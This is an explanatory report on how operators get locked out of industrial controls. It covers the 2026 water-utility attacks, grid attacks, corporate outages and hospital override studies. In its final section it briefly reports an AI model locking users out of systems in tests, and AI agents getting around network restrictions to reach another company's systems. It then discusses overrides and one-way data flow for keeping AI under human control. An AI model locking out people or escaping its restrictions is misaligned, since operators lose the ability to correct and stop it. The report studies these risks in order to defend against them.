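The tower made the lockout survivable. It gave the process a long safety time, in the sense used for the overfilling tank, and residents lengthened that time by turning off their taps. A town that pumped straight from the well into the pipes would have lost pressure much sooner.

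Accounts differ on how the crew got the plant running again. The mayor, Nate George, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, writes that workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. Both accounts may be true if the crew ran the pump by hand while somebody reloaded the controller. The difference matters because manual control supports the case for emergency controls outside the software, while a restored backup supports the case for preparing a way back in.

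After the attack, the city disconnected the plant from the internet, and in early August its two public works employees were still running it by hand. George explained in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that nobody could change anything without being inside the plant. The intruders had locked Braham out of its controls for an hour or two, while the city's own response cut off remote access for at least a week. Disconnecting the plant was sensible, but if something had gone wrong at night, somebody would have had to drive in to deal with it. CISA's August guidance tells utilities to remove remote access they don't need and secure the rest, which takes money and expertise that a town this size may not have.

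### Clearing a password nobody knows

An owner who doesn't know the password on one of these controllers has to wipe it. The battery procedure for the MicroLogix 1400 is only one version. Rockwell Automation published instructions for four models, and all of them need somebody at the controller:

| Controller | How to clear the password | Instructions published |
|---|---|---|
| MicroLogix 1400 | Cut the power and disconnect the battery | 30 July |
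| MicroLogix 1100 | Select program mode on the built-in display, then reinstall the firmware over a serial cable | 31 July |
| Micro850 | Move a switch to program mode, then reset the controller from a laptop | 18 September |
| Micro820 | Select program mode with a plug-in display or a prepared memory card, then reset from a laptop | 18 September |

Some steps are easy to get wrong under pressure. On the last two models, the laptop software offers "Upgrade", "Downgrade" and "Reset", and only "Reset" removes the password. The MicroLogix 1100 won't accept the new firmware over an ordinary network cable. A small utility locked out of its controllers on a Monday morning may not own the right cable or the programming software. The first version of the notice didn't appear until Thursday.

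Every version erases the program, as the battery procedure does, and often the contractor who built the system has the only copy. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security information centre, tells utilities to keep their own. Without a copy, someone has to rewrite the program, perhaps from old drawings, while the town runs its pumps by hand. If the intruders altered the program weeks before they set the password, a recent backup may contain their changes, so the FBI advises checking it before loading it.

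The reset procedure also shows that the password on these controllers mainly protects against people who are off site, since anyone who gets into the cabinet with a laptop can clear it. This helps the owners, who would otherwise have to buy new controllers. It means that the fence and the cabinet door are the real protection on site, as people who favour open consoles have said all along.

### Who was responsible

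Officials have publicly blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for an earlier campaign against US controllers, but by late August they had not formally blamed them for the July lockouts. On 22 July, days before the water attacks, the FBI and six other agencies updated an advisory assessing that an Iranian-affiliated group has been disrupting controllers since at least March. The 30 July notice about the lockouts refers only to "malicious cyber actors". Minnesota's IT agency saw similarities in timing and technology among the attacks there but had not established that a single culprit was responsible. CISA did not name anyone in its August guidance, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

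Nextgov's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) cites two people who said that some officials suspected a group aligned with Iran of the Minnesota attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump publicly disagreed, telling a reporter, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack."

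It isn't clear whether anyone has claimed the attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports a claim by CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to the Revolutionary Guard, but McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that no known Iranian group had taken credit. The technical evidence is suggestive at best. The July advisory lists different Rockwell models from the ones that owners were locked out of later that month, though in September Rockwell said that one of the listed models, the Micro850, was also under attack.

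For a plant deciding how to set its locks, knowing who was responsible is useful mainly for estimating how often such attacks will happen. A government at war might attack many utilities in one week and then none for years, while criminals who wanted money would probably keep going. An average based on July 2026 could therefore be far too high or far too low.

### Ukraine and Poland

Intruders had locked out operators at power companies before. On 23 December 2015, they used the remote-control tools of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They then wiped some computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control centres to the substations. American investigators interviewed the companies' staff, and the US government published the findings in February 2016.

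According to the official account, the operators lost access because the intruders destroyed the equipment that provided it. The intruders may also have changed a password. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired that an operator at one of the companies saw the cursor moving by itself, lost the session, and couldn't log back in because the intruders had changed the password. That is closer to what happened in Minnesota, but it concerns only one workstation.

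Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Repairing the remote controls took much longer, and the companies were still working under constraints two months later. An owner can clear an unwanted password by wiping a controller, but a device with corrupted firmware may need replacing.

On 29 December 2025, intruders used both methods in attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the intruders loaded damaged firmware onto many of the main controllers, which then restarted endlessly. On the small converters that connect older equipment to a network, they restored the factory settings,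 changed the password and set the address to 127.0.0.1. Every computer uses that address to mean itself, so nothing else could reach the converters. CERT Polska concluded that the new passwords and addresses were meant to delay repairs. Seven months later, American water utilities found the same two settings changed, but the technique is too simple for anyone to identify the attackers by it.

The Polish farms also provide a record of access controls that worked, which incident reports seldom contain. At some farms, the operator console still had its default password, and the intruders got in and ran a program that destroyed its data. At others, the administrator's password had been changed, and CERT Polska found failed attempts to break it and no damage to the consoles. This is about as close as the public evidence comes to an experiment, since the same intruders tried the same kind of console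 on the same day. The comparison is imperfect because owners who change default passwords are probably more careful in other ways. Still, it is direct evidence in favor of strict access controls, and changing a password takes little effort.

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, had a true lockout that morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders' route back from the damage. They started at a wind farm and crossed a private cellular network that the grid company used to reach remote sites. On that network they found one of the plant's controllers, which still had its default password. They spent a week looking around inside. They failed twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's firewall, but this didn't stop them because they were already behind it.

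At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, the plant's staff found that several controllers had stopped and were locked with passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the programs from backups. The intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10, so they could presumably have locked the controllers again, but they didn't. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

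Contractors had been working at the plant, so its managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska had heard about the other attacks that day and treated it as a possible intrusion. The reset that brought the plant back had also wiped the controllers' logs, and with them possible evidence of who caused the lockout. Siemens, which made the controllers, confirmed that nobody could recover the logs.

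### When owners lock themselves out

The best-known lockouts without an attacker come from internet and telephone companies. Three of them have explained in some detail why their own engineers couldn't get in:

| Outage | What failed | Why staff couldn't get in | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 4 October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres | Remote access and internal tools depended on the network that was down | About 6 hours |
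| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | The removal of a filter overloaded the core of the network | The network for managing equipment ran over the same core | About 26 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic | Security systems blocked some of the tools that staff needed | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all |

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had to send engineers to its data centres to recover from its own mistake. The buildings were hard to enter, as intended, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even with physical access. Santosh Janardhan, who led the company's infrastructure work, later acknowledged that this hardening had slowed the recovery. He still thought it worthwhile because it improved security every day and the delay would matter only in rare events.

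People who favour strict locks often quote this considered judgement from someone who had just dealt with the consequences. But Janardhan was weighing break-ins against six hours without social media, and the balance is different if the delay floods a town or stops its water. He also gave no count of the break-ins that the hardening had prevented.

The outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, affected more than 12 million customers, interrupted card payments across the country and left some people unable to reach emergency services. Consultants who reviewed it for the Canadian telecommunications regulator found that engineers working remotely lost access to the equipment when the core network failed. Many also lost phone service, because staff used Rogers' own mobile service. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

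The trouble at Rogers began when engineers removed a protective filter. Nobody typed a wrong password, and no security rule blocked anyone's access. The lockout seems to have come from a shared dependency, and looser login rules probably would not have shortened it. Rogers has since separated its management network from the one that carries customers' traffic.

Cloudflare's outage is better evidence against strict locks, because the company named its own security controls as one cause of the delay. After a second, shorter outage on 5 December 2025, it published a plan admitting that both had taken too long to fix. Access controls had kept some engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that were down. Some customers were locked out too, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used a Cloudflare product to tell people from robots. When that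 product failed, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't log in to change their settings.

Cloudflare planned to keep its access controls and improve the way around them. It would review its break-glass procedures, remove circular dependencies or find quick ways past them, and hold drills more often. It set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for processes that give the right people access in an emergency. Meta and Cloudflare learned similar things about their own security, and neither decided to remove it. That is some evidence that the security is worth keeping, though both companies sell services to people who would leave if an intruder got in.

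None of the three companies was running a pump or a boiler. Among machines that can kill people, the closest case is Germanwings flight 9525, where someone who meant harm used the airline's own safeguard, the cockpit door, to keep out the captain. In the July attacks, intruders similarly used the password feature on utilities' own controllers against them. Some of the worst lockouts involve both attackers and safeguards, so a case can't always be assigned to one or the other.

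### What never reaches a report

These cases show that both attackers and the owners' own safeguards lock operators out, and how people recovered. We can't tell from them which happens more often, because of how lockouts become public.

The accidental lockouts that worry advocates of open consoles are the least likely to leave a public trace. An attack on 30 towns brings in the FBI, the state and the newspapers, and Meta has to explain an outage that billions of people can see. But if an operator at a small plant mistypes a password five times and has to wait half an hour, and the tank rises without overflowing, there may be only a line in a log. The operator has no reason to call a federal agency and may prefer that the supervisor not find out.

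Invented numbers show how many lockouts during emergencies could go unnoticed. Suppose each plant has one emergency a year, at a random moment, and six accidental lockouts a year, each lasting 30 minutes. The account is then locked for 3 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the emergency has a 1 in 2,920 chance of happening during a lockout. A single plant might go thousands of years without that happening. But the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems. If they were all like this one, about 51 operators a year would face an emergency with a locked account, which happens to equal the CSIS count for July. These cases would be spread across the year and the country, so nobody would see a pattern.

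The true figure could be much lower, since many small plants don't limit wrong passwords. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that lockouts and emergencies occur independently. If hurried people mistype more, as opponents of lockouts argue, lockouts will be more common during emergencies. If one emergency in 100 made an operator lock the account, the number would rise from 51 a year to about 1,500. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share of emergencies that cause a lockout, which no incident report includes.

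Cases in which a lock kept intruders out are just as hard to count. An intruder who tries a password, fails and moves on to the next address leaves a few log entries, which may go unread. CERT Polska found the consoles that survived, but only because the intruders had damaged other equipment at the same sites. CISA's figure for July 2026 covers systems that intruders targeted. There is no matching figure for controllers reachable from the internet with a good password, so nobody can work out how much the password helped.

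The first report of a lockout may also give the wrong cause, or the cause may never be established. Staff at the Polish plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, while Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected that their own fault was a huge attack. If no outside body like CERT Polska questions a plant's explanation, the plant may reload its controllers, blame the contractor and carry on. The public record therefore probably omits some attacks, as well as the accidents that nobody mentions.

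Very few public cases involve the lockouts most relevant to a control room. In the July reports, as in the Polish ones, intruders changed equipment settings. Nobody describes an operator who hit a failed-login limit while trying to stop something dangerous. This may almost never happen, plants may have followed the standards' advice and turned the limit off for their operators, or the people involved may fix the problem without making it public.

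### Why every camp can claim July 2026

Many of the July controllers already had a lock, but it was switched off until an intruder turned it on. People who disagree about locks can therefore all find support for their views in what followed.

The most obvious argument for strict locks is that an intruder can set a password if the owner hasn't. A strong password would have given the intruders something to break first, and judging by the Polish consoles, they might have given up. But Rockwell Automation revised its notice on 10 August to make clear that a password is not the main defence, and that owners should first take the controllers off the internet. Owners can also lose the passwords they set, and Rockwell tells them to keep theirs in a password vault "so access is not lost". If hundreds of small utilities set controller passwords this autumn, some will have lost them in five years' time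 and will have to wipe their controllers, as the July victims did.

People who oppose ever locking out an operator can answer that they never defended leaving systems open to the internet, and that the July intruders were not physically present. After all, a lock stopped the operators. The weak point in this answer is that a forgotten modem lets outsiders in just as a forgotten remote desktop program does.

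Supporters of a monitored emergency route can cite the backup in Braham. The utility had prepared a way back in, with a clean copy of the program, the right cable and somebody who had practised the reset. The July incident also shows that such a route has to be out of an intruder's reach. A spare emergency account stored on the controller might not have helped, because an intruder who can change one password may be able to change another. The reset worked because it required physical access to the equipment. But wiping a controller sets off no alarm and leaves no record of who did it, so it lacks the monitoring that these supporters consider essential.

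The best evidence on what kept the water flowing favors controls that need no login. Staff in New Jersey ran the equipment by hand on site, and staff in Braham took over the pump. Manual operation worked less well where nobody was nearby. In Clayton County, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and pressure fell far enough to trigger the boil-water notice. Manual operation also wears people out. Two people can look after Braham's plant for a week or two, but they also need sleep and have other work to do.

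What happened in July is strong evidence against connecting an unprotected controller to the internet, which no camp recommends. It is weak evidence on whether a control room console should lock after five wrong passwords, because the accounts mention no such lock. That question depends more on how operators behave at a login screen than on how intruders behave.

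## Whether people use locks and overrides as designers expect

Designers who limit users to five failed logins assume that legitimate users seldom fail five times in a row, and those who install an emergency override assume that staff will use it only in emergencies. Researchers can test both assumptions with logs and observation, but most of the evidence comes from offices and hospitals, and very little from control rooms.

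### How often honest users fail

In *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003), Brostoff and Sasse analysed ten weeks of login attempts by 386 users on a system that did not restrict attempts in the usual way, so users could keep trying. They found that 10% of attempts failed, and predicted that allowing ten tries instead of three would cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%.

Even if they were right, more than half of the requests would remain. Someone who has mistyped a password will probably get in with a few more tries, but someone who has forgotten it may not get in with a hundred. A higher limit at an operator console would therefore help operators who mistype in a hurry, but those who forget their password would still need another way in, such as a role account that stays logged in or a sealed key. The higher limit need not weaken security, since one extra digit in the password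 more than makes up for the additional guesses.

In *You have three tries before lockout*, Renaud and colleagues explain that it is hard to find the best limit on login attempts by experimenting on a live system, because a failed attempt may come from a user trying to remember a password or from an intruder, and extra tries might let the intruder in. They instead used a simulator that models users' password habits and attacks from inside and outside an organisation, and concluded that a three-try limit "might well be too stringent". To check the simulator, they increased password sharing and confirmed that more people then used other people's credentials, a test that almost any sensible model would pass.

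Both studies support looser limits, but neither counted lockouts during emergencies. The table below gives the chance that somebody uses up every try, assuming each try fails independently at the same rate. The 10% rate comes from data, and the other two are guesses at how often tries might fail when people are in a hurry.

| Share of tries that fail | 3-try limit | 5-try limit | 10-try limit |
|---|---|---|---|
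| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 40% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 60% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 165 |

The earlier estimate that 1,500 US water operators a year might face an emergency with a locked account is based on the assumption that one emergency in 100 causes a lockout. With a five-try limit, operators would have to fail 40% of their login attempts to reach that rate, which is four times the failure rate Brostoff and Sasse found.

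Real failures tend to come in runs, however, so the table probably understates the risk. Every try fails if caps lock is on or if somebody keeps typing last month's password. People also have many passwords to confuse. Inglesant and Sasse, in *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, asked 32 staff in two organisations to keep a password diary for a week, and the diaries covered 196 passwords, about six each. An operator could type another system's password several times before noticing.

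### When the override becomes routine

Monitored emergency overrides only work if people rarely use them, but in hospitals they have often become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that used overrides extensively. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for their use to be considered exceptional.

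*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from a Norwegian study of the same kind of override. About 45% of users had used it, and staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records with it. These second-hand figures fit what Rostad and Edsberg describe.

Hospital staff have ordinary reasons for using overrides so much. Koppel, Smith and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, note that doctors in training change departments every 30 days. If their permissions cover only the current department, somebody has to redo them every month. Even then, a colleague may ask them about a former patient whose record they can no longer open. Rostad and Edsberg found that when staff gave informative reasons for an override, those reasons suggested ways to meet the need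 without one. A plant could use its own override log in the same way, to find missing permissions.

Norway's national audit office tested a more elaborate design in 2014. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* covers four large hospital trusts, where auditors watched staff use the record system in four departments each. The trusts had three kinds of access:

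- Normal access covers patients under treatment in the employee's own area.
- "Actualised" access also opens the records of patients in other departments, or who have left or not yet arrived, once the employee gives a reason.
- Emergency access extends this to every patient, across general medicine, psychiatry and addiction treatment.

Only two of the four trusts used emergency access at all. Restraint may not be the reason, because in one of the record systems at the Oslo trust, actualised access already opened nearly everything, so staff there had little need for more. Actualised access had a different fault at the North Norway trust, where one employee giving a reason also opened the record to other staff, across general medicine and psychiatry, for 24 hours. In a plant, this would be like an emergency key that unlocks the pump for every account on the network.

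Henry (2025) reports in *Myth or fact?*, written for the American Medical Association, that some American organisations require staff to break the glass for every patient. Hospitals can use the feature to stop employees from looking up colleagues who are patients. If it covers every patient, though, it becomes a routine screen to click through, and reviewers can no longer take its use as a sign that something unusual happened.

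Automated drug cabinets are a closer comparison for a plant, because the override releases something physical. A nurse normally takes a drug from the cabinet after a pharmacist has verified the order, and the override skips that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on the cabinets, cites several studies in which unnecessary overrides were a problem. The causes include poor training, confusion over which overrides the hospital permits, and queues at the cabinet. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions in time, so that nurses don't have to take the drug before the order exists.

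None of those causes is an emergency. People seem to use an override whenever it is easier than the proper route, so the emergency route should take longer than an ordinary login but less time than the process allows. The sealed cabinet in the earlier example meets both conditions. But if a slow identity server made an ordinary login take longer than opening the cabinet, operators would probably break the seal every week.

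### Who reads the log

Supporters of overrides rely on later review to keep people honest. The Norwegian auditors found very little of it. The table shows what each trust did and how many incidents involving the record system it registered from 2011 to 2013:

| Trust | Emergency access in use | Checks of the access logs | Incidents registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | No | Twice a year for well-known patients, and after complaints | About 6 to 15 |
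| Bergen | Yes | Emergency access every month, others now and then | 159 |
| St. Olavs | No | About 10 a year | 5 |
| North Norway | Yes | 45 in three years | 22 |

Bergen registered far more incidents than the other trusts. It may have had more misuse, or it may have looked harder and reported more. Three trusts, including Bergen, told their own managers that staff underreport incidents. The table counts any breach of the rules for handling patient information as an incident, so it can't show what share of overrides were improper. Only North Norway knew what had happened to the people involved. It dismissed two and gave nine a written warning.

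Reviewers also had little useful information. The reasons that the record systems offered staff often didn't fit their work, and the systems accepted any word, or even a single character, in place of a real reason. Eight years earlier, Rostad and Edsberg had judged that uninformative reasons and the size of the log made auditing for misuse infeasible. All four trusts told Riksrevisjonen that their checks were unsuited to catching staff who snoop. The cases St. Olavs uncovered came from specific suspicions and patients' tips.

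The amount of data is a serious obstacle to reviewing look-ups. Staff at the Oslo trust looked up patient records more than 100 million times a year. At 10 seconds per look-up, checking them all would take about 160 full-time reviewers.

Software can do the first check for unauthorised access. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre in the United States flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access to patient records in the first seven months of 2018. None of them belonged to the patient's treatment team or had permission to see the record. That is about two people a day at one institution, which suggests that some Norwegian trusts found only a handful of cases because they did so little checking.

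Yeng and colleagues tested standard machine-learning methods on simulated hospital logs. With one approach, the best precision was 0.655, meaning that about two-thirds of flagged accesses were malicious. With another, three methods reached 0.998. Detecting misuse in real logs would be harder because it is rare. If software wrongly flagged only one legitimate look-up in 1,000, the Oslo trust would still get about 100,000 false alarms a year. Better software would reduce that number, but it couldn't determine the reason for an access if nobody had recorded it.

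Plants are much better placed to review overrides. If operators used the sealed key even three times a month, a supervisor would have 36 cases a year to read and could ask each person what happened. Worthless reasons would still be a problem, because an operator whose tank is filling will pick the first one on the list. The phone call the next morning therefore matters more than the reason selected.

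### Ways round the lock

Strict locks depend on people using them as designed. Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 specialists in security and computing. They concluded that working around security rules is normal in hospitals, and that staff often learn the workarounds as correct practice. Because they relied on interviews and observation, they give no rates, and their examples may be more striking than typical cases, but they saw these practices in many places.

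Hospital staff wrote passwords on notes stuck to medical devices, and units shared a password taped to the machine. Emergency supply rooms had the door code written on the locked door, in case a clinician forgot it when a patient needed something. One software vendor gave out stickers for displaying a username and password on the monitor.

People also defeated automatic logouts. At one hospital, staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that detected whether anyone was at the computer. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A doctor complained that a dictation system logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in to. The doctor estimated that logging back in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, or nearly 90 logins.

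These habits also cause harm. A technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports. Some doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open. Strict locks would have helped in both cases, but the hospitals already had locks, and staff had found ways around them.

Hospital staff who informally share a password get the weaknesses of a shared account without the safeguards that ISA asks for, such as a guarded room and a known group of people. This is a reason for plants to openly give the control room a role account, since a plant that bans shared logins may end up with them anyway and not know it.

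People who want strict locks can reply that the problem is slow logins, and that a badge tap would remove the reason to cheat. The Norwegian evidence doesn't settle this. In Oslo, staff in three of the four departments said that colleagues had borrowed each other's logins, and staff in one Bergen department said the same had happened there until a reorganisation in 2013. The auditors recorded no borrowing at St. Olavs, which required a personal card as well as a password. But staff at North Norway also denied any borrowing, and nothing in the audit suggests they had cards. The auditors also relied on what staff chose to tell them.

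Control room operators have less reason than nurses to get around login rules, because one login can last a whole shift. Technicians who move between machines all day might have to log in at each one, so the hospital findings probably apply better to them, and they are the most likely to leave passwords written inside cabinet doors.

### Setting the lock that was intended

After July 2026, many small utilities had reason to put passwords on their controllers, and a usability study gives some idea of how people might handle the task. In *Usability Study of Security Features in Programmable Logic Controllers*, Li, Ramokapane and Rashid (2024) asked 19 people, 13 of whom considered themselves experienced, to connect a Siemens controller to a computer, restrict access to it with passwords, and create a login for an operator console. The researchers watched them work and then interviewed them.

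The controller had four access levels. The lowest had no protection, the second required a password for changes, and the third required one for everything except consoles and diagnostic data. The highest, "Complete protection", required a password for all access. It was the last option on the list, and users who selected it then had to set passwords for the other three levels. Most participants went to the top of the list because they expected the strongest option there, but the top option was "No protection".

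Other parts of the software also misled people. Some thought that "Go online" meant connecting to the internet, when it meant connecting to the controller. An orange bar appeared when the connection worked, and many took it for a warning. The software had no save button, so participants closed and reopened windows to see whether their changes had been saved. Some did not realise that they had to send the new settings to the controller as a separate step.

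That last mistake is the most dangerous one for a water utility. An engineer could type a password into the software, close the laptop and leave the controller as open as before. The opposite mistake could cause a lockout. If someone picks "Complete protection" because it sounds safest but doesn't give the operator console a password, the console might stop showing the tank level.

The study tested how people set up locks, not how they get through them in a hurry. It covered one manufacturer's software in a laboratory, and all the participants were men. Li and colleagues don't claim that the results generalise, although they found similar steps in Rockwell and Mitsubishi products. Even so, the study weakens the argument that a password puts almost no burden on an owner. That may be true of an ordinary login screen, but 19 people with some knowledge of control systems struggled with this software.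 One experienced participant admitted that he still didn't fully understand it after several years. A utility that sets controller passwords should therefore test them from another computer and check that the console still works.

### Logging in against the clock

None of these studies timed operators logging in while an alarm sounded, so the second and third rows of the table of failed attempts are still guesses. Those rows matter more than the first because the dispute over lockouts is about people in a hurry.

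Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital system that refused to let users log in if they were already logged in elsewhere, and did not usefully tell them where. Nurses often got called away from a computer without logging out. A nurse who had left a session open and then put on a sterile gown for surgery had to take the gown off or shout for a colleague outside the sterile area to end the session. A plant operator in gloves and a chemical suit would have the same trouble if the console allowed one session per person and the operator's other session was open across the site.

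Fingerprint readers can also fail. At a large city hospital, doctors had to sign death certificates with a digital thumbprint, but the reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all of them. The hospital could tolerate this because a certificate can wait, although the record then named the wrong doctor. If a pump had the same reader, only one operator could stop it.

Speed may matter as much as errors. A one-minute login like the one on the dictation system would make no difference in the earlier example of a tank that overflows after 12 minutes. But if the tank overflowed after two and a half minutes, an operator who noticed the problem after 2 minutes would not finish logging in before it overflowed.

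Plants could collect the missing numbers by starting emergency exercises from a locked screen, with operators in whatever gloves they normally wear, and recording each try. One plant could not learn much alone, because even if 20 operators did this and none got locked out, the true lockout rate could still be as high as 14%. It would take about 300 exercises without a lockout to be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 100, the rate assumed in the estimate of 1,500 a year. An industry association could reach that number in a year by pooling results from 30 plants with ten exercises each. Supporters of strict locks and of open consoles would both have reason to accept the result, because it measures what they disagree about.

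### Staying able to run the plant by hand

People who want emergency controls outside the software assume that staff can still use them. Crews in Braham and New Jersey did use such controls in July 2026, but the public accounts contain little about how often they had practised. Those accounts also describe utilities that coped, and a crew that struggled to find a valve would have little reason to tell a reporter.

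People may not understand procedures they rarely use, as happened in the Norwegian hospitals. In one Oslo department, neither a nurse nor two levels of managers knew that the nurse was entitled to use actualised access. Elsewhere, a psychiatric nurse did not know that they had access to general medical records. All four trusts had compulsory online courses on information security, but the auditors still found that staff knew little about the three kinds of access or when to use them. Operators who have only read about a handwheel may similarly know little about it or when to use it.

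North Norway's course could also lock people out, because the system automatically closed new employees' access if they did not pass a test within 30 days. At a plant that copied this rule, an operator could lose access in the second month of the job, perhaps on a night shift when nobody could restore it.

Annual or quarterly drills give each crew little practice when the crews take turns. Suppose a plant has five shift crews and six emergency tasks to practise by hand, and drills one crew on one task every 90 days, the interval Microsoft recommends for testing emergency accounts. Each crew would practise once every 15 months and repeat a given task about every seven and a half years. If each crew instead practised one task a month during a quiet part of a shift, it would cover all six tasks twice a year. This would take 60 short sessions a year instead of four large ones. It probably suits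 a plant with handwheels that can be turned without stopping production. Where practising means shutting something down, managers will be tempted to put it off.

Disuse is a problem for both the emergency key and the hand valve, and so for two of the four camps. Open consoles avoid it because operators use them in an emergency exactly as they do every day. Supporters of never locking operators out seldom mention this advantage.

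### From patient records to pumps

Hospital and plant overrides differ in several ways, most of which make the plant's job easier. A doctor may need any patient's record without warning, so administrators cannot grant the right permissions in advance. An operator needs the same pumps and valves every day, so a plant can grant nearly all the necessary access beforehand. The Norwegian figure of half of patient records is no guide to what a plant should expect, except perhaps for visiting operators and contractors.

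Misuse is also easier to see in a plant. Only the log shows that somebody has read a neighbour's medical record, whereas stopping a pump changes the flow. Colleagues may notice that within minutes, but the harm may be done by then. A hospital can register 159 incidents in three years and go on treating patients, but one wrongly opened valve might destroy a chemical plant. Drug cabinets are a better warning for plants than medical records are, because a nurse can't take back a drug that the patient has swallowed.

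The hospital evidence supports emergency keys that can only stop pumps and close inlets, and gives little support to keys that can do everything. It also supports strict locks on actions that nobody needs in an emergency, such as loading a new program, since few operators would have a reason to work around these locks.

The effect of a warning screen may carry over less well. Some of the Porto doctors who turned back at the break-the-glass warning were presumably only curious, and the warning protected a patient's privacy. Others may have had a good reason but lost their nerve, or found the information another way. In a plant, that kind of hesitation could let a tank overflow. The plant's warning should be short, and managers should tell operators beforehand that they won't be punished for breaking the seal if the alarm turns out to be false.

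## Who keeps control when software holds the credentials

An ordinary controller opens and closes valves automatically, but it can't change who may log in. Some newer programs can, because an engineer has given them an administrator account. Such a program can lock people out even when there is no intruder and nobody has mistyped a password. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had, in some tests, locked users out of systems it could access.

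A program can also take control away from an operator who is still logged in. Suppose the operator lowers a tank's target level from 3 metres to 2.5, and an optimisation program resets it to 3 a second later. The console accepts every command, but the tank keeps filling. The operator needs an override that disconnects the program and that the program cannot use or disable.

A break-glass account may not be enough, because a program that manages accounts can disable the emergency one too. Keeping the password from the program may not help either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents, programs that plan and act by themselves, got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an emergency route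 is on the same network as such an agent, weaknesses in that network could expose the route too.

### Advice for plants that use AI

In December 2025 CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published joint advice on AI in control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* says that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

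For other uses, the advice depends on what the program can do. If it only makes recommendations, such as replacing a bearing, the plant can put them through its usual procedure for approving changes. A program that alters the control logic needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. CISA suggests requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The plant still has to decide what happens while the program waits. If a fill pump keeps running, the tank could overflow before anyone answers, so the program should stop the pump before asking for approval.

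The agencies also want any process run with AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and emergency procedures to cover how to bypass or replace the AI. For the tank, this could mean that the controller keeps its old rule for switching the pump on and off, and goes back to that rule when the program fails or the operator removes it. Somebody has to test the old rule now and then.

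Suppliers can take the choice away from the plant by selling devices with built-in AI. CISA notes that some of these devices may need an internet connection. It tells owners to ask whether the product can work without one, and to specify in the contract when AI features can be switched off and that the operator controls the switch. A utility that spent August taking its controllers off the internet would have good reason to ask whether a new device needs a connection.

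A one-way flow of data does the most to prevent a lockout. The plant sends its readings to the AI and gives it no lasting access to the control network. A program that can't send commands can't change a password or undo an operator's change to a target. It also can't run the plant, so this arrangement suits maintenance forecasts better than control. Where a program does act, the agencies advise logging its actions under an identity distinct from any person's. An operator whose target keeps changing could then check the log to see whether a colleague or the software is changing it.

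### What European law will require

The agencies' advice is voluntary, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the temptation to trust it too much, and decide not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

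The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. That probably covers a program that shuts a valve to protect a main, but not one that predicts next month's demand. The Act mostly exempts systems already in service when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

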